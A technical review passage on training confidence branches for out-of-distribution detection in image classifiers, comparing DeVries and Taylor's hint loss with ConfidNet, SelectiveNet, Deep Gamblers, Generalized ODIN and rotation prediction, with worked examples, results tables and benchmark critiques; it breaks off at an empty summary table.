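A large network trained on a small dataset can learn to classify every training image correctly. DeVries and Taylor commonly saw this happen, after which the confidence value $c$ began to fall on images that should have been easy and quickly became unreliable as a score. They attributed this to the lack of misclassified examples. That explains why the branch stops learning about errors, but not why $c$ falls, since one might expect it to be high everywhere when no errors are left.

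As long as the penalty is below the budget $\beta$, the rule keeps lowering the penalty's weight $\lambda$, until it is small enough for training to use hints on some inputs. Suppose 10% of the training images are hard, with an error rate of 50%, and the other 90% are easy, with an error rate of 1%. A budget of 0.3 then leads to a $\lambda$ of about 0.082, and the best confidence values are 0.14 for the hard images and 0.89 for the easy ones. If the network then memorises the training set, so that the error rate is 0.1% in both groups, $\lambda$ falls to 0.0029 and the best confidence value becomes 0.74 for both. The value for the easy images drops even though the classifier makes fewer errors on them, because the hard images no longer use up most of the budget.

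The confidence value stops distinguishing the two groups when their error rates no longer differ. Lower error rates alone don't cause this. If both rates had fallen tenfold, to 5% and 0.1%, $\lambda$ would also have fallen tenfold and the two confidence values would be unchanged.

When the penalty for hints is very small, trivial differences between correctly classified images also affect the confidence value. An image whose correct class gets a probability of 99% needs no hint when $\lambda$ is 0.29, but its best confidence value is below 0.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.0029. A user would reasonably take that value for a warning, although the classifier is right and almost certain.

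DeVries and Taylor make the training images harder to classify by cropping and flipping them at random and applying Cutout, which masks randomly chosen regions of each image. The network sees a different version of each image in every epoch, sometimes with part of the object hidden, so it continues to make mistakes. They used the same augmentation to train the networks without a confidence branch, so Cutout does not favour the branch in comparisons between the two.

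They also suggest early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted everything. The stopping point needs some care. Jaeger and colleagues point out that average precision with errors as the positive class, a common measure of how well a score finds errors, is typically highest at the very start of training, because a poor classifier makes many errors. Stopping at the best value of this measure would therefore give a good result on the measure but a bad classifier.

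Janus-Shiau also found that OOD detection became a little worse when the digit classifier was highly accurate, and attributed this to the same shortage of errors that affected DeVries and Taylor's networks.

A steady supply of errors also has a drawback, because the branch learns whatever kind of error is common. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, adapted the method to networks that assign a class to every pixel of a road scene. These networks usually keep making errors during training because pixels on the edge between two objects are hard to classify. In one of the two networks they tested, the branch seemed mostly to learn to highlight those edges. Its confidence value was informative about edges, but this was of little use for detecting an unknown object on the road.

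### Hints on half of each batch

Hints also make the class head learn less from difficult images. DeVries and Taylor describe this as a very strong form of regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits its training data. They see some benefit in this, because the network then ignores outliers and noisy regions.

But hints can also leave complicated class boundaries unlearned, so DeVries and Taylor mix in the label for only half of the images in each batch. For an image with a correct-class probability and a confidence value of 0.1 each, a hint cuts the gradient on the correct logit from −0.90 to −0.01. If the image gets a hint half of the time, the gradient averages about −0.46, so the image keeps about half of its usual influence on the classifier. They compare this practice to exploration in reinforcement learning, where a system has to try uncertain actions to learn from the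 results.

The branch still learns from the half with hints, but the balance shifts. Only half of the errors now pull $c$ down, while the penalty pushes it up on every image, so the best value for a group becomes

$$c^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + e/2}$$

The weight adjusts to the change automatically under a budget, settling at 1.43 times the error rate instead of 2.86 times. If the weight is fixed, the confidence values change instead. Angus and colleagues fix $\lambda$ at 0.5 and give hints on a random half of the pixels, which has the same effect on $c$ as a weight of 1 with hints everywhere.

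Nielsen's code instead sets $c$ to 1 for the half of the images without hints before it computes the penalty, so they add nothing to the total but still count in the average. An average penalty of 0.3 over the batch is therefore 0.6 over the images with hints, and the geometric mean of $c$ for those images is 0.55 instead of 0.74. The same budget thus has different effects in different programs.

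### The training step and its later versions

One pass through the training data looks like this. The starting weight and the size of the steps come from Nielsen's code, and the rest follows DeVries and Taylor's description.

```
before training:  λ = 0.1,  β = 0.3

for each batch of images x with labels y:
    x = randomly crop, flip and mask x
    p, c = network(x)        # class probabilities, confidence values

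    for a random half of the batch:  p' = c·p + (1 − c)·y
    for the other half:              p' = p

    task_loss = mean of −log p'[correct class]
    penalty   = mean of −log c over the whole batch
    update the weights to reduce  task_loss + λ·penalty

    if penalty < β:  λ = λ / 1.01
    otherwise:       λ = λ / 0.99
```

DeVries and Taylor repeated this for 200 or 300 epochs, depending on the network. Later versions mostly keep the loss and change how $\lambda$ is set or where hints are given.

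| Version | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Where hints apply |
|---|---|---|
| DeVries and Taylor | adjusted to a budget of 0.3 | half of each batch |
| Nielsen | the same, in steps of about 1% | a random half of each batch |
| Angus and colleagues | fixed at 0.5 | a random half of the pixels |
| Lu, Zeng and colleagues | starts at 30 and decays | half of each batch |
| pytorch-ood | fixed, 1 by default | every image of a known class |

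The translation system of Lu, Zeng and colleagues departs furthest from the budget. They found that hints early in training, when the network is still fragile, led to much worse translations. They therefore start with a very high price and lower it on a fixed schedule, where $t$ counts the weight updates:

$$\lambda(t) = 30\,\exp(-t/45{,}000)$$

At a weight of 30, the best confidence value is at least 0.97 even for words that the network always gets wrong, so there are practically no hints. The weight falls to about 1.07 after the full 150,000 updates. Training on two smaller datasets used a faster decay, with a decay constant of 12,000 instead of 45,000, and stopped after 30,000 updates.

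Neither this schedule nor a fixed weight adjusts to how many errors the network still makes. Both prevent $\lambda$ from collapsing until hints carry almost no penalty, but they still let $c$ drift towards 1 once errors become rare. The version in pytorch-ood also gives hints on every training image, so users have to add their own safeguard against the network failing to learn its decision boundaries.

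Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise write the loss with a plain weight and refer to DeVries and Taylor for the details. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's formula applies a softmax to the branch's single output, which would return 1 for every input, so implementations should use DeVries and Taylor's sigmoid instead.

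## Flagging inputs with the confidence value, and the first test results

A trained confidence branch gives one number per image, and a detector needs a rule for turning it into a decision. DeVries and Taylor flag an image $x$ as OOD when its confidence value is at or below a threshold $\delta$:

$$g(x;\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{flag}) & \text{if } c(x) \le \delta \\ 0 \ (\text{accept}) & \text{if } c(x) > \delta \end{cases}$$

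For an accepted image, the class head predicts the class as usual. A small change in $\delta$ can sometimes make the detector much better or worse.

DeVries and Taylor compare thresholds by their detection error, which is the average of the share of ID images that the rule flags and the share of OOD images that it accepts. They report the lowest detection error across all thresholds. In the ten-image example with scores A and B, the best threshold for score A is 0.65. It flags one of the six ID images and accepts one of the four OOD images, for a detection error of 21%. Liang and colleagues use the same name for the error at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so the figures in the two papers are not comparable.

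### Nudging the image before scoring it

DeVries and Taylor also tested an optional extra step, adapted from ODIN. It nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the confidence value instead of the top class probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x(-\log c)\big)$$

The network first computes $c$ for the original image. A backward pass then gives the slope of the penalty $-\log c$ with respect to each pixel value, and each value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the penalty. A second forward pass on the altered image gives the confidence value used as the score. The predicted class still comes from the original image.

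The step raises $c$ for unfamiliar images too, so it helps only if familiar images gain more. A short calculation shows what this depends on. The confidence value is the sigmoid of the branch's output $u$, so whatever raises $u$ also raises $c$. For a small step,

$$u(\tilde{x}) \approx u(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x u \rVert_1$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute slopes over all the pixel values. Suppose that a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have $u = 1$, and so $c = 0.73$. If the slopes add up to 1,000 for the familiar image and 200 for the unfamiliar one, a step of 0.001 raises $u$ to 2 and 1.2. The confidence values become 0.88 and 0.77, and a threshold can now separate two images that had the same score.

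The gap therefore widens if the branch's output responds more steeply to the pixels of familiar images than to those of OOD images. Liang and colleagues found that the corresponding slopes for the softmax score were larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images, even when the two had the same score. DeVries and Taylor observed that $c$ rose more for ID images. This is an empirical pattern, since the hint loss has no term that controls these slopes. It also holds only for small steps. Liang and colleagues found that a very large $\varepsilon$ made detection worse, probably because the linear approximation no longer applies.

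### The 2018 experiments

DeVries and Taylor trained VGG13, which is a plain stack of layers, and DenseNet and WideResNet, which have connections that skip over layers. They trained each network on SVHN and on CIFAR-10, five times per setting, and report the averages.

DeVries and Taylor trained separate networks without a confidence branch and used those for MSP and ODIN. Any difference in the results therefore combines the effect of the new score with the effect of the hint loss on the features. MSP results from the networks with a branch would have helped to separate these effects, but DeVries and Taylor do not report them.

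Liang and colleagues had prepared the OOD images. They took 10,000 test images each from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of ImageNet photographs, and from LSUN, which shows scenes such as bedrooms and churches. The networks accept images of 32 by 32 pixels, so they made two versions of each set, one by cutting out a random patch of that size and one by shrinking the whole image. They also shrank the 8,925 images of iSUN, another set of scenes. DeVries and Taylor pooled all five sets for their summary results. The pool contains 48,925 images, according to *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), which also uses it.

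The table gives FPR95 on the pooled images, in percent.

| Network | Training data | MSP | ODIN | Confidence value $c$ | $c$ after perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | SVHN | 12.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| WideResNet | SVHN | 15.7 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| VGG13 | SVHN | 14.2 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 40.9 | 7.8 | 28.9 | 16.2 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 36.1 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 18.9 |
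| VGG13 | CIFAR-10 | 41.6 | 20.2 | 19.2 | 11.2 |

The confidence value had a lower FPR95 than MSP in all six settings, and on each of the five image sets separately. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was with VGG13, where FPR95 fell from 41.6% to 19.2% and AUROC rose from 93.9% to 97.1%. The gain was smaller with DenseNet, where FPR95 fell from 40.9% to 28.9% and AUROC rose from 94.1% to 95.3%.

DeVries and Taylor consider the pooled set the closest to real use, because one threshold has to work for all five kinds of image. This reason applies to the detection error but not to FPR95, whose threshold depends only on the ID images. The pooled FPR95 is therefore the average of the five separate figures, weighted by the number of images in each set.

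### A failure on random noise

The pool leaves out two further test sets, each with 10,000 images of random noise. One draws every pixel value from a uniform distribution and the other from a Gaussian. For the networks trained on SVHN, the confidence value flagged almost all of these images, with an FPR95 of at most 0.5%. The results on CIFAR-10 varied much more:

| CIFAR-10 network | Uniform noise: MSP | Uniform noise: $c$ | Gaussian noise: MSP | Gaussian noise: $c$ |
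|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 74.9 | 11.7 | 66.1 | 57.3 |
| WideResNet | 60.4 | 17.9 | 68.6 | 30.4 |
| VGG13 | 20.7 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 84.1 |

VGG13's confidence value worked best on photographs but worst on noise, where it accepted 84.1% of the Gaussian images as in-distribution. The hint loss does not prevent such errors.

The failure looks milder on the other metrics. For the same network and Gaussian noise, AUROC was 90.1% and the best detection error was 9.5%. A detection error of 9.5% means that the two error rates add up to 19%, so at the best threshold the detector accepted at most 19% of the noise and flagged at most 19% of the CIFAR-10 images. A threshold moderately stricter than the one that accepts 95% of familiar images would thus have caught most of the noise, so many noise images must have had confidence values just above the 95% threshold. A user who had set that threshold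 from familiar images alone would not have known this.

### The comparison with ODIN

With perturbation, the confidence value beat ODIN in five of the six settings. The exception was DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the confidence value had an FPR95 of 16.2% and ODIN had 7.8%.

The confidence value also beat ODIN in the same five settings without perturbation, though only narrowly for WideResNet and VGG13 on CIFAR-10. Perturbation made almost no difference on SVHN, where FPR95 was already about 5% or lower. On CIFAR-10, it reduced false acceptances by between a fifth and almost half.

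These gains depended on having OOD images for tuning. DeVries and Taylor tried a range of step sizes and kept the one with the lowest detection error on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, much as Liang and colleagues had done for ODIN. The comparison with ODIN is therefore fair in this respect, but MSP has no step size to tune. Liang and colleagues argue that the choice of OOD images for tuning hardly matters, but Zhang and colleagues count tuning on test data among the practices that make published results too optimistic.

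The unperturbed confidence value has no step size either, so its FPR95 and AUROC do not have this problem.

### Setting the threshold without unfamiliar images

Someone who deploys a detector usually cannot collect examples of every kind of input it might receive. DeVries and Taylor suggest using images that the classifier gets wrong as stand-ins for OOD images. Their method runs the classifier on labelled images held out from training, then picks the confidence threshold that best separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones.

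The test used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and the pooled images as OOD. The table gives the detection error in percent, first with the threshold set on real OOD images and then on misclassified images.

| Network | MSP, set on OOD images | MSP, set on mistakes | $c$, set on OOD images | $c$, set on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| WideResNet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
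| VGG13 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

The substitute threshold raised the confidence value's detection error by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, which DeVries and Taylor regard as acceptable. It raised MSP's error by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. As a result, the confidence value's advantage over MSP shrank with WideResNet and VGG13, and with DenseNet its error became higher than MSP's.

In every test, the threshold chosen using misclassified images was higher than the best threshold for OOD images, so the detector flagged more in-distribution images than necessary. DeVries and Taylor see some merit in this, since the same threshold is also best for detecting the classifier's errors. The higher threshold also suggests that misclassified CIFAR-10 images tended to have higher confidence values than these OOD images. If so, the branch did more here than recognise images that resemble its past mistakes.

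The method has two practical limits. An accurate classifier makes few mistakes to learn from. At 95% accuracy, it misclassifies only about 50 of 1,000 held-out images. The method also assumes that unfamiliar images will score no higher than misclassified ones, and this can't be checked using the held-out images.

### Artefacts in the resized images

In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) traced the artefacts in the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN files to a faulty resizing procedure. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) notes the same artefacts.

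To see how easy the artefacts make detection, Tack and colleagues built a score that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives a measure of how rough the image is, and compares the total with the average for the training images:

$$s(x) = \Big|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m \mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Big|, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

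Here $M$ is the number of training images, and a high $s$ marks an image as unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this score had an AUROC of 95.7% on resized LSUN and 90.5% on resized TinyImageNet. Tack and colleagues then remade both sets with a correct resizing operation, and the AUROC fell to 44.1% on LSUN and 52.8% on TinyImageNet, about what guessing would give.

DeVries and Taylor's figures look less impressive beside these. On resized LSUN, the confidence value had an AUROC of 95.4% with DenseNet, 96.0% with WideResNet and 97.5% with VGG13, while MSP had 93.7% to 94.6%. A measure of roughness thus beat MSP with all three networks and the confidence value with DenseNet. This shows that a detector could do well on these images by responding only to the artefacts, but not that the confidence branch did so.

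How much a detector benefits from the artefacts varies widely. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, shrank the same 10,000 LSUN images in four ways and tested several scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The crudest method copies the nearest pixel, which leaves the most artefacts and gives images most like the old LSUN files. The other three blend neighbouring pixels. FPR95 for MSP was 41.5% with the crude method and 45% to 48% with the others. For a detector based on Gram matrices, which detects unusual activations inside the network, it rose from 1.8% to between 46% and 49%. That is still far better than chance, but the detector lost its large lead over MSP. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, even MSP got much worse, with its FPR95 rising from 69% to between 80% and 84%.

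None of these tests included a confidence branch, but DeVries and Taylor's own results give an indirect check. The cropped images were never shrunk, so they do not have resizing artefacts. Averaging the TinyImageNet and LSUN results for the CIFAR-10 networks gives these FPR95 figures, in percent:

| Network | Cropped: MSP | Cropped: $c$ | Resized: MSP | Resized: $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 40 | 24 | 42 | 32 |
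| WideResNet | 34 | 20 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG13 | 41 | 22 | 43 | 17 |

The confidence value also clearly beat MSP on the cropped images, so the artefacts cannot explain all of its advantage. With DenseNet and WideResNet, it did better on the cropped images than on the resized ones. VGG13 was the only network with better results on the resized images, as one would expect if the artefacts helped, and it also had the best pooled result.

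That pattern is much stronger in the networks trained on SVHN. Their confidence value had an average FPR95 of about 1% on the resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images but 9% to 11% on the cropped ones. The resized sets therefore lower the pooled figures considerably, to 4% to 5%. MSP also did worse on the cropped images, at 20% to 24%.

The criticism applies directly to the 2018 results on resized TinyImageNet and LSUN, which make up 41% of the pooled images. It also affects the whole comparison with ODIN and the test of thresholds set on the classifier's mistakes, because both use the pooled images. The iSUN images, another 18% of the pool, were shrunk too, but Tack and colleagues did not examine them. The criticism does not affect the results on cropped images and noise.

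Cropped images are an imperfect substitute, however. Liang and colleagues point out that a small patch shows only part of a scene, so it is statistically less like a CIFAR image than a shrunken photograph is. Telling these patches apart from whole objects is easier than recognising a new kind of object.

### Familiar classes among the unfamiliar images

TinyImageNet has another flaw that affects the tests on CIFAR-10. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that 1,207 of its 10,000 test images show CIFAR-10 classes, including six breeds of dog. It is reasonable for a detector to accept these images, but the test counts each acceptance as an error. A detector that judged images only by class and accepted 95% of those showing CIFAR-10 classes would have an FPR95 of at least about 11%.

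Yang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 0.46% for ODIN, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. At that rate, ODIN accepted at most 46 of the images it was supposed to flag, so it must have flagged at least 96% of those that show familiar classes. It was evidently responding to where the images came from. When Yang and colleagues moved those images to the familiar side and used photographs without an obvious difference in source, ODIN's FPR95 rose to 55.0%. In 2018, ODIN beat the confidence value only with DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and it may have done so by responding to the source of the images more than to their classes.

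DeVries and Taylor did not test on images of new classes from the same source as the training images. Liang and colleagues ran this test on ODIN by training networks on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and using the other 20 as OOD. ODIN's FPR95 was between 78% and 81%, compared with 21% to 54% for the same networks on TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images.

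## Other ways to train a branch without outlier data

The hint loss trains the confidence branch only on familiar images, without an explicit target for the confidence value. Later methods also use only familiar images but replace the hints with other signals. Some were proposed to catch a classifier's errors on familiar data, and their original tests hardly involve unfamiliar inputs.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

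*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) trains the branch to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The method, ConfidNet, takes an ordinary trained classifier, freezes its weights and runs it on the training images to record this probability for each one. If the classifier gives an image of a dog 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the branch's target is 0.2, whereas the MSP is 0.7.

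A small network of five fully connected layers then takes the penultimate features and outputs a value $\hat{c}$ between 0 and 1 through a sigmoid. Training minimises its squared distance from the target $p$, averaged over the $N$ training images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{c}_i - p_i)^2$$

New images have no label, so the true-class probability is unknown and $\hat{c}$ serves as an estimate of it.

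This target is a good indicator of whether the answer is right. If the correct class has more than half of the probability, no other class can have more, so the answer is right. If it has less than $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the answer is wrong. For CIFAR-10, the answer may be right or wrong when the probability is between 0.1 and 0.5, but Corbière and colleagues found that right and wrong answers overlapped very little in that range.

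The second stage adjusts the features as well. Changing the shared layers would change the classifier's answers, so Corbière and colleagues copy those layers and fine-tune the copy together with the branch. They lower the learning rate and turn off dropout, which randomly disables units during training. The original network still chooses the class, so its answers don't change. A longer version of the paper, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), also uses the branch to decide which of a network's own answers on unlabelled road scenes are good enough for further training.

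The original tests measured how well the branch detected the classifier's errors on familiar images. This table gives the average precision in percent, with errors as the positive class. The last column shows results for a branch trained on held-out images (10% of the data) instead of the classifier's training images.

| Data and classifier | MSP | Branch, training images | Branch, held-out images |
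|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 57.4 | 33.4 |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 48.2 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |

The gain over MSP was large for the simple MNIST network and modest elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an error rose only from 91.5% to 92.1%. Fine-tuning the copied layers added one percentage point on CIFAR-100, more than half of the gain there.

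Training the branch on held-out images helped only on CIFAR-100, and only slightly. A classifier memorises many of its training images, so it gets a larger share of held-out images wrong. On CIFAR-100, VGG16 was right on 95.6% of the training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. However, an accurate classifier makes few errors on a small held-out set, which leaves the branch little to learn from.

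A simpler target would be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When Corbière and colleagues trained the branch on such labels, average precision fell from 49.9% to 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.5% to 49.0% on CamVid, a set of road scenes with a class for every pixel. They suggest that the true-class probability carries more detailed information. Two correctly classified images with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 would both be labeled 1, but their true-class probabilities give the branch different targets, so it can learn from barely correct classifications when errors are rare.

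They also tried dividing the true-class probability by the MSP, which makes the target exactly 1 for every correct prediction. This worked worse than the plain probability on CIFAR-10 but better on CamVid, which has millions of pixels, many of them misclassified.

### A quota of accepted images

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) also uses an exam analogy. The exam has one question on each of ten topics, but students need to answer only five. A student who revises the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who revises all ten. Similarly, a classifier that will reject a fifth of its inputs could specialise in the rest.

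Their network has three heads on the same features. One predicts the class, and one outputs a selection value $g$ between 0 and 1, which is high for images to accept. The third is a second class head that is useful only during training. If $\ell_i$ is the classification loss on image $i$, the first two heads minimise

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i g_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda\,\max(0,\ \kappa - \bar{g})^2$$

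The first term is the average loss weighted by $g$, so the network can reduce this term by giving badly classified images a low $g$. The second term penalises an average $\bar{g}$ below the target coverage $\kappa$, which stops the network from lowering $g$ everywhere. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32.

The third head is trained on all the images with an ordinary loss, which has the same weight in the total as the selective loss. Without this ordinary loss, the network would favour some images before it had learned useful features, and so tend to overfit to the wrong ones.

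The share of images a network accepts can differ from its target coverage. A network trained for 75% coverage accepted 80.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images when the cut-off on the selection value was 0.5. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the cut-off using held-out images, which need no labels. With 5,000 held-out images, their bound puts the true coverage within about two percentage points of the target with 95% probability. The bound assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution, so it does not limit how many unfamiliar images the detector will accept.

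Training a network to reject some images also changes its features. In a network trained for 70% coverage, rejected images of different classes mixed together, mostly in a central cluster, while an ordinary network kept the classes fairly well apart. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that the network's capacity goes to the images it will accept, and that the cluster makes rejection easier. They did not examine whether images of new classes would fall into the same cluster.

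### Keeping part of the stake

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds one more output to the class head itself. It uses the analogy of a horse race in which a gambler divides a stake among the horses but may keep some of it. A bet on the winning horse returns $o$ times the amount bet, and the money kept back stays the same.

For a classifier with $m$ classes, the softmax covers $m+1$ outputs, and the last one is the reserve $r$. The loss for an image whose correct class gets probability $\hat{p}$ is

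$$-\log\left(\hat{p} + \frac{r}{o}\right)$$

A high reserve marks an input to reject. The payoff $o$ must be between 1 and $m$. Below 1, the best strategy is never to bet, and above $m$, spreading the stake over all classes is always profitable.

A little algebra shows how close this is to the loss of DeVries and Taylor. Write $c = 1-r$ for the share of the stake that is bet, and $q$ for the fraction of that share on the correct class. The two losses are then

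$$\text{Deep Gamblers: } -\log\left(cq + \frac{1-c}{o}\right) \qquad \text{hint loss: } -\log(cq + 1 - c) - \lambda\log c$$

A hint counts in full but carries a separate penalty. The reserve has no penalty, but only $1/o$ of it counts, so for a single image it is either full or zero. With a payoff of 2.2, which worked best on CIFAR-10, the dog with $q = 0.2$ would get a full reserve, because 0.2 is less than $1/2.2$, or about 0.45. An image with $q = 0.5$ would get none.

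The payoff also determines which kinds of uncertainty the reserve can reflect. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. At a payoff of 2.2, betting half the stake on each returns 1.1 times the stake whichever is right, so betting beats keeping the money. At 1.8, the same bets return only 0.9 times the stake, so the best choice is to keep everything. In theory, a network trained with the higher payoff therefore keeps no reserve for an image evenly split between two known classes. Liu, Wang and colleagues give less importance to the ideal reserve than to the features the loss produces, which they consider better separated.

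Low payoffs can make training fail. On CIFAR-10, networks with a payoff below 6.3 learned only to abstain unless they were first trained with the ordinary loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues used the ordinary loss for the first 100 epochs.

They also ran one small test with unfamiliar data. The network learned to separate two overlapping clusters of points, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and then received a third cluster centred on (5, −5). It rejected the new points about as readily as those on the class boundary, whereas an entropy score rejected them only after most of the other data. But (5, −5) is equally far from both training clusters, so it lies on the extension of the ideal boundary. A cluster at (5, 5), well inside one class's region, would have been a stricter test.

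### Four losses on the same images

Suppose the training data consist of three equally large groups of images, with nearly identical features within each group. The classifier gives every answer a probability close to 1 but gets 1% of the first group wrong, 10% of the second and 50% of the third. The losses then determine the best output for each group. For SelectiveNet, each error counts as a loss of 1.

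| Loss and output | 1% errors | 10% errors | 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint loss, $c$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| ConfidNet, $\hat{c}$ | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| SelectiveNet, $g$ with 80% target coverage | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Deep Gamblers, $1-r$ with payoff 2.2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

ConfidNet's best output is the average of its targets. Here the targets are close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones, so their average is close to the share of right answers. For Deep Gamblers, the best reserve is the error rate times $o/(o-1)$, capped at 1.

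SelectiveNet is the only method whose output for a group depends on the other groups. The 80% quota covers the two easier groups and part of the third, so $g$ does not distinguish between error rates of 1% and 10%. If the rest of the data were harder, $g$ could accept an image that it now rejects, even though the image's features are the same.

In this idealised case, all four losses turn the error rate on familiar images into a score, each on its own scale, and none ranks a group with more errors above one with fewer. Their results can still differ in practice, because they change the features in different ways and are affected differently by a shortage of errors. But replacing the hint loss with one of the others adds no direct information about images from outside the training data.

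### Dividing the class scores by a learned number

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, do not train their extra output to predict errors. Their aim was OOD detection without any OOD images, even for tuning. The argument starts from the fact that a classifier's probabilities assume that the input belongs to one of its classes. If $d_{\text{in}}$ stands for "the input is familiar", the rule of conditional probability gives

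$$P(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{P(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{P(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 0.10 probability of being familiar and a 0.09 probability of being both familiar and a cat. The classifier's probability for "cat" is then 0.09/0.10, or 90%, even though both of those probabilities are low.

Hsu and colleagues build the same division into the network and compute each logit as

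$$v_k = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

Each score $h_k$ measures how well the features match class $k$. The divisor $g$ is a single number between 0 and 1, which a linear layer and a sigmoid compute from the same features. Training uses the ordinary class labels and loss, with no target value for $g$.

The best-known version uses the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for each class as $h_k$. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with ten classes and $g = 1$ the top probability could not exceed 45%. The network has to lower $g$ to reduce the loss further. With two classes, a lead of 0.6 between the scores gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 65% at $g = 1$ and 99.8% at $g = 0.1$. An unusual image with a lead of 0.3 needs a $g$ of 0.05 to reach the same 99.8%. This is roughly why Hsu and colleagues expect both $h$ and $g$ to be lower away from the bulk of the training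 data.

For misclassified images, however, the same loss pushes $g$ in the opposite direction, because a larger divisor flattens the probabilities and reduces the loss on a wrong answer. So $g$ is not an estimate of the error rate, and the equations do not guarantee that it will behave like the probability that an image is familiar.

Either the largest $h_k$ or $g$ can serve as the OOD score. The main results use $h$, partly because it can both choose the class and reject the input, and partly because $g$ was less reliable in the experiments. With classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both scores beat the corresponding networks without the division, but $g$ failed on CIFAR-100. Hsu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because $g$ improved considerably with heavy dropout, which removed 70% of the inputs to the two branches. The success of Generalized ODIN is therefore mostly evidence for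 training class scores with a divisor, and only weak evidence for using the divisor as a confidence branch.

They also perturb the image before scoring it but, unlike DeVries and Taylor, choose the step size without OOD data. They try six step sizes and keep the one that most increases the total score of held-out in-distribution images.

The method did very well on the usual mixture of other datasets, but less well on new classes from the same source. When Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs of 173 kinds of object and tested on photographs of 172 others, their cosine score had an AUROC of 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for MSP.

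### Recognising how far an image is turned

In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotate each training image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and train an extra head to predict the rotation from the penultimate features. Nobody has to label the rotations by hand, because the program that rotates the images also supplies the labels. The class head trains at the same time, so the rotation task shapes the features that both heads use.

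To score a new image, the network processes all four rotations. The rotation error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the true rotation:

$$R(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid x_r)$$

where $x_r$ is the image turned by $r$. If the head gives the right answer 95% each time, the error is 0.05. If it can only guess, it gives each rotation 25% and the error is 1.39. An image that the head finds hard to orient is probably unlike the training images.

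Hendrycks and colleagues combine this error with a measure of how far the class probabilities are from uniform, $\mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p]$, which works about as well as MSP. With higher values for more familiar images, the score is

$$\mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p] - R(x)$$

The published formula adds the two terms, but one of them has to change sign. Confident class probabilities indicate a familiar image, while a large rotation error indicates an unfamiliar one.

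The rotation puzzle can miss outliers that have a clear top and bottom. A patch of gravel has no right way up, so its rotation error is likely to be high, but the network may correctly predict the rotation of an apple tree even if it was never trained on trees. Results for a CIFAR-10 classifier fit this explanation. FPR95 fell from 45.4% with MSP to 8.9% with the rotation puzzle on textures, but only from 45.9% to 44.9% on CIFAR-100, which shows upright objects of new classes.

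The puzzle does not depend on classification errors, so it works even with a single class, where a classifier could not make any. For that case, Hendrycks and colleagues also shifted the images and added two heads to predict the vertical and horizontal shifts. When trained on one CIFAR-10 class and tested against the other nine, the network had an average AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 87.3% for a network trained to separate the class from a large collection of outlier images.

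The methods differ most in what supervises the extra output:

| Method | Supervision | Does the classifier change? | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
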